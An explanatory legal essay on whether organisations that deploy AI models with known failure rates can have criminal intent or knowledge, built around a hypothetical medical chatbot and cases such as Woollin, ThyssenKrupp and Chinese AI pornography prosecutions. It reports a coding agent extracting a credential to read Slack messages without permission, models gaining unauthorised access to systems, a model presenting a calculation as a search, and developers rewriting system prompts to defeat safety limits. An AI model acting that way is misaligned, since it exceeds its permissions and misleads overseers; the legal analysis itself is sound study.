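# Criminal intent standards and AI harms that were known in advance only as a risk

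## Harm known in advance only as a rate

Criminal law rarely punishes people merely for causing harm. For most serious offences, a prosecutor must also prove that the defendant wanted the harm, knew it would come, or saw a serious risk of it and went ahead anyway. Organisations that deploy AI models are hard to place in these categories because they often know only the rate of harm. Before launch, they can estimate roughly how often a model will do something harmful, but they can't predict when, in what form or to whom. It is unsettled whether this knowledge amounts to a guilty state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, calls the issues novel and says it is uncertain how prosecutors and courts will respond.

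The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. One company may fill all three roles.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Conventional software gives the same output for the same input, as Atkinson and Morrison explain in *Unsettled Law* (2024), whereas generative AI works by probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Engineers want this randomness. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), variety in the draws tends to make text more fluent and even improves accuracy on reasoning tasks. But the model computes each new set of probabilities from the text so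 far, including the tokens already drawn, so a single unlikely draw can take the rest of a reply in an unusual direction.

At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token, and one would expect the variation to disappear. It shrinks, but some remains. In the tests in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), two older and fairly small models received identical prompts repeatedly at temperature zero. One of them, gpt-4o-mini, gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and the other, llama3.1-8b, in about 9%. The wording of the outputs mostly overlapped, so the typical difference was slight. (In an answer about medicine, of course, a slight difference may be the one between 5 and 50 milligrams.)

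*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this leftover variation mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Users cannot see the other requests, so from their side the variation is random.

Stochastic behaviour varies from run to run, so one can predict it as a rate but not case by case. Engineers can remove this variation, but that would not let a deployer foresee the harmful instance. A perfectly repeatable model would give the same wrong answer to the same question every time, but the deployer would still have to know which questions those were, and users keep typing things that no tester has tried. A deployer's ignorance of the next failure therefore comes partly from stochastic behaviour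 and partly from not knowing what the next user will ask.

### How testers arrive at a rate

In principle, developers can measure a model's failure rate by running it many times and dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. The hard part is finding test conversations that resemble real use. Developers have traditionally tested on deliberately difficult prompts, which help them discover what can go wrong but are poor for estimating how often it will.

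OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an alternative in which testers take recent conversations with an existing model, stripped of identifying details, and delete the last reply. The new model writes a replacement. An automated grader checks each replacement for listed kinds of misbehaviour, and the proportion that fails is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in these ways after release.

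OpenAI used a version of this method to produce a figure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. The company replayed 54,218 tasks its staff had given Codex, its coding agent, using another model to simulate the responses of outside tools. A monitoring model graded the results for unwanted behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers conduct that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, or about one per 1,600 tasks (0.063%). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 on the same tasks. In one flagged case, the user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Nothing in the conversation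 indicated that anyone had permitted this.

Because 34 is a small count, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 0.04% and 0.09%, assuming the flags arose independently. OpenAI also presents the figure as a signal about internal use, since outside customers set different tasks. Searches of real records yield low counts too. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases of its Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

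These forecasts can be badly wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is the full paper behind OpenAI's method and compares predicted rates with those observed after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. But one kind of misbehaviour, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented the step as a search, was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 replies and occurred at 35.2. The method also cannot be expected to detect anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. So a deployer who "knows the failure rate" usually has an estimate that applies to the traffic the testers sampled and may be far off. This matters in a criminal case because the issue is often what the defendant actually believed at the time.

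Because a rate is an average, quite different patterns of error can produce the same one. A model might have a tiny chance of error in every conversation, or it might be reliable almost everywhere but nearly always wrong about one drug in children under two. A deployer who has found the second pattern knows much more than a rate, because it can recognise dangerous conversations when they occur. The difficult legal cases are those in which testers have found no such pattern and the failures look scattered.

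### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Lawyers divide an offence into two parts. The *actus reus* is what the defendant did, the circumstances in which it happened and any result that the offence requires. The *mens rea* is the mental state that must accompany it. A limited class of offences, called strict liability offences, requires no *mens rea*. These typically concern things like explosives and toxic substances. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* explains that the evident danger of such things is supposed to put people on notice that regulation is likely.

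For everything else the usual American reference point is the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and from which many US states took their definitions. It has four mental states, in descending order of blame:

- A person acts *purposely* when it is that person's conscious object to engage in the conduct or bring about the result.
- A person acts *knowingly* when aware of the nature of the conduct and the relevant circumstances, and practically certain that the result will follow.
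- A person acts *recklessly* when consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- A person acts *negligently* when failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk that he or she should have perceived.

For recklessness and negligence, the Model Penal Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Ordinary carelessness, which can support a civil claim for damages, is not enough.

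Recklessness differs from negligence in that a reckless person is aware of the risk. A manager who has read a published failure rate can hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk. That leaves open whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and whether awareness of it could amount to something more serious than recklessness.

### Whose state of mind

The defendant here is a person or a company. Much of the legal writing on AI begins with a separate question, whether an AI model could itself have a guilty mind.

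Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that present-day AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do. They worry that rules based on intention might therefore shield the use of AI from liability. They propose that the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where a human doing the same thing would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose. They reason that the law considers a person's actual thoughts largely to protect human liberty, so that people are not frightened out of lawful speech or action, and that software has no such liberty and cannot be frightened.

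Ayres and Balkin's argument works well in the two fields for which they develop it, defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. It is much weaker in a criminal court, where a person, not the program, may be on trial and facing prison. The reasons for asking what that person really knew then apply in full. Replacing knowledge with reasonableness would tacitly turn an offence of knowledge into one of negligence. Their argument is best read as a case for new rules of liability. Under existing criminal statutes, prosecutors must still prove the deployer's own mental state.

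Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, go further towards treating the machine's conduct as intentional. They offer factors for deciding when a court should do so in applying a particular legal rule, and they treat that question as separate from whether the machine should have legal personhood. Even a court that adopted their factors would have to find out what the company's staff knew before convicting them of an offence that requires knowledge.

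If a model helps a user who sets out to commit a crime, the provider might be an accomplice. Just Security distinguishes this secondary liability from the primary liability of someone who commits an offence directly. In the United States, an accomplice must generally have meant the crime to succeed, and knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough. Just Security contrasts the prosecutions of Backpage executives and FedEx. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to evade detection and coached the advertisers, and three executives who went to trial were convicted. FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. These cases offer little guidance where the user is honest. A patient who asks a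 chatbot how much medicine to take is not committing a crime that the provider could assist, so any offence would be the deployer's own.

Just Security considers it unlikely that awareness of generalised risks alone would be enough for direct liability. That forecast is based on a handful of cases about cars and other hazards. The label "generalised" also fits a measured failure rate poorly, because such a rate is much more definite than a sense that the technology might go wrong, though less definite than a warning about a particular patient.

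### The medical chatbot

Suppose a medical chatbot gives seriously harmful dosing advice once in every 100,000 conversations. Patients at a small clinic have 1,000 conversations with it a year, and patients of a national health service have 10 million. Both organisations know the error rate from the developer's test report. Neither wants anyone hurt, and nobody has found a pattern in the errors.

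The risk of a harmful answer in any single conversation is one in 100,000 for both the clinic and the national service, so the sensible prediction is that nothing will go wrong. But the clinic can expect one harmful answer in a century, whereas the national service can expect about a hundred a year, which makes at least one in any given year almost certain.

The clinic could not have discovered the error rate itself, so it depends on the developer's figure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 conversations contains an error, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations in a row without one. The clinic would take three hundred years to reach that number. The national service would pass it in eleven days, although it would still need somebody to check the answers.

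No employee of either organisation reads the advice before the patient does. The human conduct that a prosecutor could charge is therefore the managers' decision to launch the chatbot or keep it running. The relevant state of mind is the one they had when they made that decision, which may have been months before a patient reads the wrong dose.

It also matters which part of the offence the mental state attaches to, since one offence may require different mental states for conduct, circumstance and result. For example, a statute might prohibit giving medical advice that is wrong and so causes serious injury. Giving the advice is the conduct, its wrongness is a circumstance and the injury is the result. Both organisations give advice on purpose, through the chatbot, but neither knows that any particular answer is wrong. Injuries will be fewer than errors, because some patients will ignore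 the bad advice and some pharmacists will catch it.

A legislature could require knowledge for the first of these elements, recklessness for the second and only negligence for the third. The deployer's awareness of the rate would then have to meet a different test for each element. If a statute uses "knowingly" once without distinguishing among elements, the Model Penal Code applies it to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. If the statute specifies no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. The same test report, received by the same manager, might therefore support a conviction under one statute and fall well short under another.

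## Intention, from purpose to acceptance of a possible harm

In most legal systems, murder and many other serious offences require intention. In ordinary speech, people intend whatever they are trying to bring about. Lawyers use the word more broadly, to a degree that varies by country. If a deployer did not want the harm, an English jury could find intention only if it was sure the deployer had foreseen the harm as virtually certain. In Germany or Italy, it can be enough that the deployer foresaw the harm as possible and accepted it.

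### Purpose

Direct intention, which the Model Penal Code calls purpose, covers the harm a person aims at and any harm that is a means to that aim. Someone who burns down a warehouse for the insurance money intends the fire as well as the payout. The philosopher Antony Duff suggested testing for direct intention by imagining that the harm does not happen and asking whether the person has failed. The arsonist has failed if the warehouse is still standing. If the clinic's medical chatbot gives no harmful answers for a year, the clinic's managers have not failed at anything. They know about the error rate and tolerate it, but they are not trying to produce errors.

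Knowing the rate more exactly would make no difference, because purpose depends on what a person is trying to do and hardly at all on the odds. A sniper who fires at a very distant enemy intends to kill, even if nine such shots in ten miss. Suppose a resentful engineer secretly alters a medical chatbot so that it recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation in every 100,000, at random. The engineer intends every injury that follows, even though the altered chatbot has the same error rate as the clinic's and a tester who only counted errors could not tell them apart.

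Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, doubts that intention is simple to establish even in deliberate misuse, because someone who uses an AI system as a weapon may not understand how it works, and so cannot be certain, or even think it likely, that it will carry out the plan. But criminals are often unsure of success, as a sniper may be, and courts do not usually treat that as a lack of intention. The system's unpredictability matters more when a prosecutor has to show that the defendant's act caused the harm.

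Intent is plainest when someone has built or altered a system to do the prohibited thing. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a state official who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. Coco compares the official's act to personally pulling a trigger.

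A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, ruled on a real system of this kind in 2026. Legal Daily's *Developers Jailed for "Training" an AI Model to Output Obscene Images for Profit* (2026) describes how a programmer found a foreign pornographic chatbot and decided to make money from a similar one. The programmer's team of six rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user input, and used other techniques to defeat an existing model's safety limits. Users paid for explicit chats and pictures. Investigators picked 12,500 still pictures at random, and more than 9,000 were obscene. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and it sent all six to prison for between three and four years. The high proportion of obscene pictures is good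 evidence of what the system was for, but this was a case of purpose because the developers planned to produce such material. They would have had the same aim if the system had succeeded only one time in ten.

### Virtual certainty

Direct intention leaves out some people whom almost everyone would call murderers. The textbook example is a man who puts a bomb on an airliner to collect insurance on the cargo. He would be pleased if the passengers all survived, but he knows they won't. Lawyers call this oblique intention, which means foreseeing a result as virtually certain without wanting it.

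The leading English case is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died of a fractured skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, and the trial judge told the jury that they could find this intention if Woollin had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The Lords quashed the murder conviction and substituted manslaughter. Legum's *R v. Woollin* quotes Lord Steyn as saying that "substantial risk" had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness". A jury has to be sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this.

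It is still unclear whether foreseeing a result as practically certain is itself intention or only allows a jury to find intention. Some language in Lord Steyn's speech supports the first view. The Court of Appeal took the second in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), though it thought there was very little difference between the two. The Model Penal Code avoids the problem by classifying such foresight as knowledge.

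A manager who thinks about any one conversation with the medical chatbot foresees, correctly, that the advice will almost certainly be safe. This is about as far from *Woollin* as one can get, and it would remain so if the chatbot were a hundred times worse. Further testing would not close the distance either, since it would only give the manager a more reliable small number. (Whether near-certainty across millions of conversations counts is a question about knowledge.)

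The answer might change if testers had told the manager that the chatbot almost always multiplies the dose of one heart drug by ten when the patient is an infant. Suppose the manager left it running unchanged, and a parent then asked about that drug. The manager would have foreseen harmful advice in this type of conversation as virtually certain. But a murder charge requires foresight of death or serious injury, and a pharmacist might refuse to dispense the dose. The defence would raise this, and whether it succeeded would depend on how far the manager was actually counting on pharmacists.

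### Accepting a possible harm

Many civil-law countries recognise a lower form of intention called *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harm as possible and accepts it. English law treats most people in this state of mind as reckless, so a killing that is manslaughter in England may be intentional homicide, and sometimes murder, in Germany.

Sachoulidou describes every form of intention as a combination of knowledge and will. The knowledge required for *dolus eventualis* is fairly easy to prove. German law requires the defendant to have recognised the result as possible and not entirely remote. A deployer who has read a test report knows that harm is possible, although defence lawyers would surely argue that one chance in 100,000 is remote. Most disputes are about the will. In conscious negligence, the neighbouring category, the defendant foresees the same harm but trusts that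 it will not happen.

A person can intend a harm without wanting it. In 1955 the German Federal Court of Justice ruled on two robbers who had planned to overpower a man. They decided against choking him with a leather strap because it might kill him, and tried a sandbag instead. The bag burst, and in the struggle they used the strap and the man died. The robbers would have much preferred him alive, but the court held that a person can approve of an unwelcome result in the legal sense by putting up with it to reach a goal. A deployer therefore gains little by showing that it regretted its chatbot's errors.

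Courts and scholars disagree about what acceptance consists of:

- **Acceptance or approval.** German courts ask whether the defendant approved of the harm or at least came to terms with it for the sake of the goal. A defendant who seriously, and not just vaguely, trusted that things would turn out well was negligent.
- **Indifference.** On a view associated with the jurist Karl Engisch, it is enough that the defendant did not care whether the harm happened.
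- **Taking the risk seriously.** Günter Stratenwerth and others find intention where a person takes the danger seriously, reckons with it and goes ahead. Someone who makes light of the danger is only negligent.

These tests can lead to different results for the same person. A clinic manager might read the error report, lie awake over it and launch the chatbot anyway because patients otherwise wait weeks for advice. This manager is plainly not indifferent. Under Stratenwerth's test, though, the sleepless nights would be evidence of intent, while a colleague who skimmed the report and forgot it would be merely negligent. Critics have long complained that the test is too lenient on thoughtless people. Under the German courts' test, the outcome would depend on whether the manager had real grounds for trusting that patients would be safe, such as a separate program that checks every dose against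 a table.

A few scholars would drop the element of will and say that anyone who acts while foreseeing a concrete possibility of harm intends that harm. Conscious negligence would then disappear, and every deployer who believed its test report applied to its own patients would intend the resulting injuries. Most lawyers consider this far too broad.

Judges cannot observe acceptance directly, so they need a way to infer it. The German jurist Reinhard Frank proposed that a defendant acted intentionally if he would still have acted had the harm been certain. A well-known objection, from 1911, concerns a young man at a fairground who bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a girl's hand. He knows that he may hit her, and he does. He would not have fired if he had been certain of hitting her, because he would have lost the bet. Under Frank's test, he therefore did not act intentionally, even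 though he risked her safety for money.

The objection matters for businesses because harming customers usually costs a company money, so most companies could truthfully say they would not have gone ahead if they had been certain the accident would happen.

### The ThyssenKrupp fire

Shortly after midnight on 6 December 2007, fire broke out on a steel-processing line at ThyssenKrupp's plant in Turin. Workers were fighting it with hand extinguishers when a hydraulic pipe burst and sprayed oil, which ignited and killed seven men. The company was closing the plant, and Harald Espenhahn, the chief executive of its Italian subsidiary, had postponed spending on fire protection for the line until the line had moved to another site. He had done this although insurers and the group's own experts had called for better protection after a serious fire at one of its German plants.

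In 2011 a Turin court convicted Espenhahn of intentional homicide on the basis of *dolus eventualis*, a surprising verdict for a workplace accident, and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years. The appeal court reduced the offence to manslaughter with conscious negligence and the sentence to ten years. In 2014 the United Sections of the Court of Cassation, the panel that settles disputed points of Italian criminal law, agreed that the offence was manslaughter. After a further hearing on the sentence, Espenhahn received nine years and eight months.

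The Court of Cassation held that accepting a risk is not the same as accepting the event. To accept the event, a defendant must have clearly foreseen a significant possibility that it would occur, weighed it against the goal, and decided to act even if the event resulted. A manager who knows of a danger and neglects it out of laziness, haste or misplaced optimism has usually not made such a decision.

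The judgment lists signs from which a court may infer that a defendant accepted the possible harm, such as how far the defendant departed from proper conduct, how long this went on, the defendant's experience, the probability of the harm, its consequences for the defendant, and the answer to Frank's question. If doubt remains, the court must choose negligence. The appeal court had already pointed out that a fire would cost the company far more than it saved by waiting, which made it hard to believe that an experienced executive had accepted a fire in exchange for those savings.

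No other decided case comes as close to the position of an organisation that deploys an AI model knowing it sometimes fails. Espenhahn had specific warnings about one production line, had the money to act on them and chose to wait. If that was only conscious negligence, managers who launch a chatbot with scattered errors, at a rate of one in 100,000 answers, should fall well short of intention under Italian law.

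Part of this reasoning may not apply well to chatbots, however. A fire that kills seven men is bound to ruin a company's finances and reputation, whereas a wrong dose harms one patient at home, and the family may never connect the injury with the chatbot. An operator that expected most errors to go unnoticed could not easily argue that they would have cost it more than it saved. Someone who keeps a chatbot running for two years while injury reports arrive also seems much more likely to have accepted the harm in return for some gain than someone who launched it last week.

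### The Berlin street race

In February 2016 two young men raced each other through the centre of Berlin at night, ignoring red lights. They were driving at around 160 kilometres an hour or more when they reached a junction that a 69-year-old man was crossing on green. One of the cars hit his jeep and killed him. A Berlin court convicted both drivers of murder in 2017.

The Federal Court of Justice overturned the convictions the following year. The trial court had found that the drivers accepted a fatal crash at the moment they entered the junction, but by then, on its own findings, they could no longer brake or swerve. Intention has to accompany the conduct that causes the death, so accepting the death only after it was too late to prevent it would not be enough. The Federal Court also found too little evidence for the trial court's assumption that the men felt as safe as if they were in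 a tank. The danger to the drivers themselves mattered because people who would probably be hurt in a crash have a strong reason to trust that there won't be one.

At the retrial the court again convicted both drivers of murder, finding that they had formed the intention earlier, while they could still have stopped. In 2020 the Federal Court upheld the verdict against the driver who had hit the jeep. It set aside the other man's conviction because the evidence did not show that the two had jointly decided to accept a death. After a third trial, the court convicted him of attempted murder in 2021.

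The drivers did not know who would be at the junction, or whether anyone would be, but this did not prevent a finding of intention. A deployer therefore cannot escape such a finding merely because its victims are unknown in advance. But the driver who killed the man could picture the event in some detail, with a car coming from the side at that crossing within seconds. Sachoulidou cites the criminal-law scholar Susanne Beck, who doubts that an abstract awareness of possible damage from an AI system is enough for intent. A deployer that has measured an error rate has a more precise awareness than that, but it still has no particular occasion to picture. In that respect, the chatbot's managers are further from intention than the racing drivers were.

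Managers are worse placed than drivers in one respect. Drivers can argue that they must have trusted in a safe outcome because a crash would have endangered them too, but managers cannot argue this because a wrong dose poses no physical risk to them.

The ruling on timing also affects deployers. An error report that reaches the managers after the launch cannot make the launch intentional, but it can bear on their later decision to leave the chatbot running. Unlike a car at 160 kilometres an hour, a chatbot can usually be stopped in minutes, so its managers can still act while the service is up.

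### Alien Chat

China's first prosecution of an AI service's operators for its obscene output depended largely on what the developers had intended. Two men released Alien Chat, a companion app built on foreign language models, in 2023. When police arrested them in April 2024, the app had about 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of them paying. The developers had earned more than 3.6 million yuan from memberships, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *Court Rules on Appeal in "China's First AI Service Provider Pornography Case"* (2026). Investigators sampled 12,495 stretches of conversation from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. The obscene ones came from 141 of the 150 users.

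In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted both men of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years and the other to eighteen months. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, the court treated their system prompts as proof of intent. In them, the men had written that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that the model could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The developers reviewed only the characters' background stories and did not substantively check what users or the model wrote.

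The defence denied that the developers intended to make a pornographic app. In *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (South China Morning Post, 2026), one developer's lawyer said his client had edited the prompt only to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and that foreign models at the time tended to produce explicit replies anyway. But the lawyer also said the prompt described explicit sexual content as "expected", which is difficult to reconcile with the denial.

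On appeal, the defence asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts would always lead to obscene replies. The results might have shown how much the prompts contributed, which bears on causation, but would probably have been less useful on intent. Article 14 of China's Criminal Law counts a crime as intentional if the offender knows that the act will have a harmful result and either hopes for that result or lets it happen. "Letting it happen" is close to *dolus eventualis*. A developer who writes a prompt that makes obscene replies much more likely, and doesn't mind when they appear, could meet that standard even if most replies are innocent.

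The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court announced its final judgment on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026), in *China's First Case of an AI Developer Jailed over Pornography Decided on Appeal*, reports that the court changed the offence from producing obscene material for profit to producing and disseminating it, and left both sentences unchanged. Press accounts that day did not include the court's reasoning on intent, so the trial court's inference from the prompts remains the fullest public explanation.

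The court did not rule that knowing an error rate amounts to intention. These developers had written instructions that invited the output, and almost every sampled customer received some of it. The medical chatbot's managers have written no such instructions, and harmful answers defeat the purpose of the service. A harder case would be a companion app with ordinary filters whose owners know that it produces an obscene reply once in 10,000. Nothing in the published reasoning suggests that a court would convict them.

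What a company does after it learns of misuse may count for more than a risk estimate it had before launch. The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* describes a study which concluded that technology companies could face prosecution in Germany if they tolerate the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. If a company knows the misuse is continuing and leaves its service unchanged, that is much stronger evidence that it accepted the harm than a pre-launch estimate would be.

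### Weapons with known error rates

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), has its own definition of intention, which military lawyers have applied to machines that make mistakes. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

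The phrase "will occur in the ordinary course of events" is hard to apply to a system with a known error rate. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes civilians for fighters in one engagement out of 200. Over the weapon's service life, one could say that such mistakes occur in the ordinary course of events. But in any one engagement, the ordinary course is that no mistake happens. The ICC's judges have come to emphasise the word "will". A pre-trial chamber in the *Lubanga* case accepted *dolus eventualis* in 2007. Another chamber rejected it in *Bemba* two years later, and the court's later judgments in *Lubanga* also required something close to virtual certainty.

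Coco tests the rule on a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city even though it has misidentified civilians before. Under pressure for results, the general dismisses the concerns, and the weapon destroys a school and kills dozens of children and teachers. Coco thinks the certainty the ICC requires could be hard to prove in AI cases. The general knew such a strike might happen but probably did not know it would.

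Some scholars think Article 30 can cover certain deployments of this kind. Coco reports a suggestion that a commander has the necessary awareness when a system trained in one environment is deployed in another where it predictably fails. If trials had shown that the weapon mistook most people carrying farm tools for riflemen, a commander who released it over farmland at harvest time would know that it was going to attack farmworkers. This argument works because the error rate is high under known conditions even though the average is low, as with the chatbot's faulty heart-drug advice. It does not help a prosecutor when the errors look random.

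The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets a lower threshold. It makes it a war crime to attack civilians wilfully, and the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol extends wilfulness to someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The commentary calls this recklessness, although a German or Italian lawyer would call it *dolus eventualis*. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach in its judgments on attacks against civilians. Coco concludes that the general could be guilty as a principal if that law governed the case. Whether the known errors amount to a crime of intention may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

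Programmers are harder to hold liable than commanders because they finish their work long before the attack and somebody else chooses where to use the weapon. Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* treats two questions as fundamental to the causal link: whether the programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and whether it fell within the programmer's own duties. In Bo's discussion of self-driving cars, a programmer may be responsible for a badly designed recognition algorithm but arguably could not foresee errors caused by wrongly labelled training data. A published error rate weakens the claim that a mistake was unforeseeable, but it does not show that the programmer knew the weapon would be used in a crowded city. Without proof of that knowledge, it is difficult to say that the programmer was aware that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events.

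## Knowledge, and whether near-certainty across many uses counts

The *Model Penal Code* classes as knowledge what English lawyers call oblique intention. If an offence includes a result, such as a death or an injury, the defendant acts knowingly if he is aware that it is "practically certain that his conduct will cause such ...". According to *People v. Mingo*, second-degree murder in Colorado requires awareness that one's actions are practically certain to result in another's death. *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code*, a draft by the District of Columbia's Criminal Code Reform Commission, defines knowledge of a result in almost the same words.

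When someone dies, whether near-certainty across many uses counts as knowledge can determine the offense. Under the Model Penal Code, a knowing killing is murder, whereas a reckless one is usually manslaughter.

The medical chatbot is far from practically certain to cause harm in any single conversation, but it is close to practically certain to cause some harm over a year of the national health service's conversations. It is disputed whether being this sure about the year as a whole, but not about any particular conversation, counts as knowledge in the legal sense.

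### How small risks add up

Let p be the chance that a single conversation produces a seriously harmful answer, and n the number of conversations. Each conversation is safe with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent of one another, the chance that all of them are safe is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. Either every conversation is safe or at least one is not, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

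1 − (1 − p)^n

For the medical chatbot, p is 1/100,000. The clinic's 1,000 conversations a year give about a 1% chance of at least one harmful answer. At 100,000 conversations the chance is 63%, even though the average number of harmful answers is one, because some batches of that size contain two or three and others contain none. At 300,000 conversations the chance is 95%.

At the national service's 10 million uses a year, the chance of a year without a harmful answer is about a decimal point followed by 43 zeros and then a 4. The expected number of harmful answers is n × p, or 100, and in most years the actual number would be between about 80 and 120.

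No statute gives a percentage for "practically certain". The percentage a court picks makes little difference for the national service, because its chance of giving at least one harmful answer passes 95% on the eleventh day of the year, 99% on the seventeenth and 99.9% on the twenty-sixth, while the clinic would take about 460 years to reach 99%.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose they arrive in bursts, because about once a year a faulty software update causes 100 harmful answers in an afternoon before somebody withdraws it. The national service still averages 100 harmful answers a year. But more than a third of years will have no faulty update, so the chance of at least one harmful answer in a year falls to 63%. A manager who knew that errors came in this way could honestly hope for a year without any harmful answers.

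It also assumes a stable average rate, which a new version of the model or a new group of patients can change without anybody noticing. Differences in risk between conversations don't matter much, because if the average is still one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is the same or slightly higher.

Finally, near-certainty depends on how accurate the reported rate is. In the tests by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, one forecast was wrong by a factor of about twenty. Even if the true rate were a twentieth of the reported one, the national service would still give an average of five harmful answers a year, and the chance of at least one would be above 99%. Doubt about the automated grader is harder to overcome. If a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the grader was mistaken and that a doctor would have passed every answer it flagged, the manager cannot be more than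 90% sure of harm, however many patients use the service.

The offence will also usually require an injury or a death, not just a harmful answer. If one harmful answer in 50 leads to a serious injury, the national service will lead to two such injuries a year on average. The chance of at least one is about 86% over one year and 98% over two. If one in 1,000 leads to a death, the chance of a death in any year is only about 10%. A prosecutor would then have difficulty proving that the managers killed knowingly, even if the court considered the whole year at once.

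To have acted knowingly, the managers must also have been aware of all this. A manager who reads "one in 100,000" in a test report and never multiplies it by the number of patients may sincerely think the chatbot is safe. A manager who has read a budget paper that forecast 100 harmful answers and set money aside for the resulting claims would find it much harder to say the same.

### From certainty to knowing harm

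Suppose that injuries are common enough for the year's outcome to be beyond real doubt, and that the managers know it. The case against them is then short:

1. The managers are practically certain that running the chatbot for a year will seriously injure someone.
2. A person who is practically certain that their conduct will cause a result causes it knowingly.
3. The managers therefore knowingly injure the patients who are hurt.

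The statement about practical certainty and knowledge is almost a quotation from the Model Penal Code, so a critic has to challenge something else, most obviously the meaning of "conduct". The word could mean running the service for a year or giving one answer to one patient, and the managers are practically certain of harm only on the wider reading. The Code defines "conduct" to include a series of acts "where relevant", but it has no test for when a series is relevant, so its definitions don't settle which reading applies.

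The phrase "such a result" refers to the kind of result that the offence prohibits, such as a death, and does not require the defendant to have had a particular person in mind. It therefore also permits the conclusion that the managers knowingly injure their patients, but a court could adopt a narrower reading that also fits the wording.

### The construction project

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons gives the fullest treatment of the problem in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes individualised knowledge, awareness that one's act will harm a particular victim, from statistical knowledge, awareness that an activity or a series of acts will very probably harm one or more people. His main example is a large construction project whose owner can confidently predict, from the industry's accident figures, that some workers will be killed or badly hurt. Going ahead is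 ordinarily not even negligent. But if the owner ordered a step knowing it would kill a particular worker, almost everyone would regard that as a very serious crime.

Simons gives a qualified defence of treating knowledge that a particular person will be harmed differently from statistical knowledge that someone will be. Almost nothing justifies killing a particular worker to finish a building, but people constantly take part in large activities that they know will injure someone, and they are usually justified in doing so. He also worries that if statistical knowledge were enough, anyone whose activity was sufficiently large or long-running would become a knowing wrongdoer, however careful they had been at each step.

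The Model Penal Code's structure makes this concern more pressing. Its definition of recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, so a builder who takes reasonable precautions is not reckless. Its definition of knowledge has no such requirement. If the builder's statistical knowledge counted, each fatal accident would be a knowing killing on its face, and the builder would need a defence. The most likely one is the Code's "choice of evils" defence, which applies where the defendant's act avoided a greater harm than it caused. That defence might work for a hospital but would be awkward for a block of luxury flats.

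Heinzerling (2006) takes the opposite view in *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law*. She argues that cost-benefit analysis, in which regulators weigh expected deaths from pollution against the expense of preventing them, is incompatible with a deeply embedded moral value, which her title suggests concerns killing people knowingly. The construction project supports Simons's reply to her, since a rule that forbids every activity in which some deaths are predictable would forbid most building work. But Heinzerling is writing about how governments should make decisions, and one can accept much of her criticism without thinking that regulators should go to prison.

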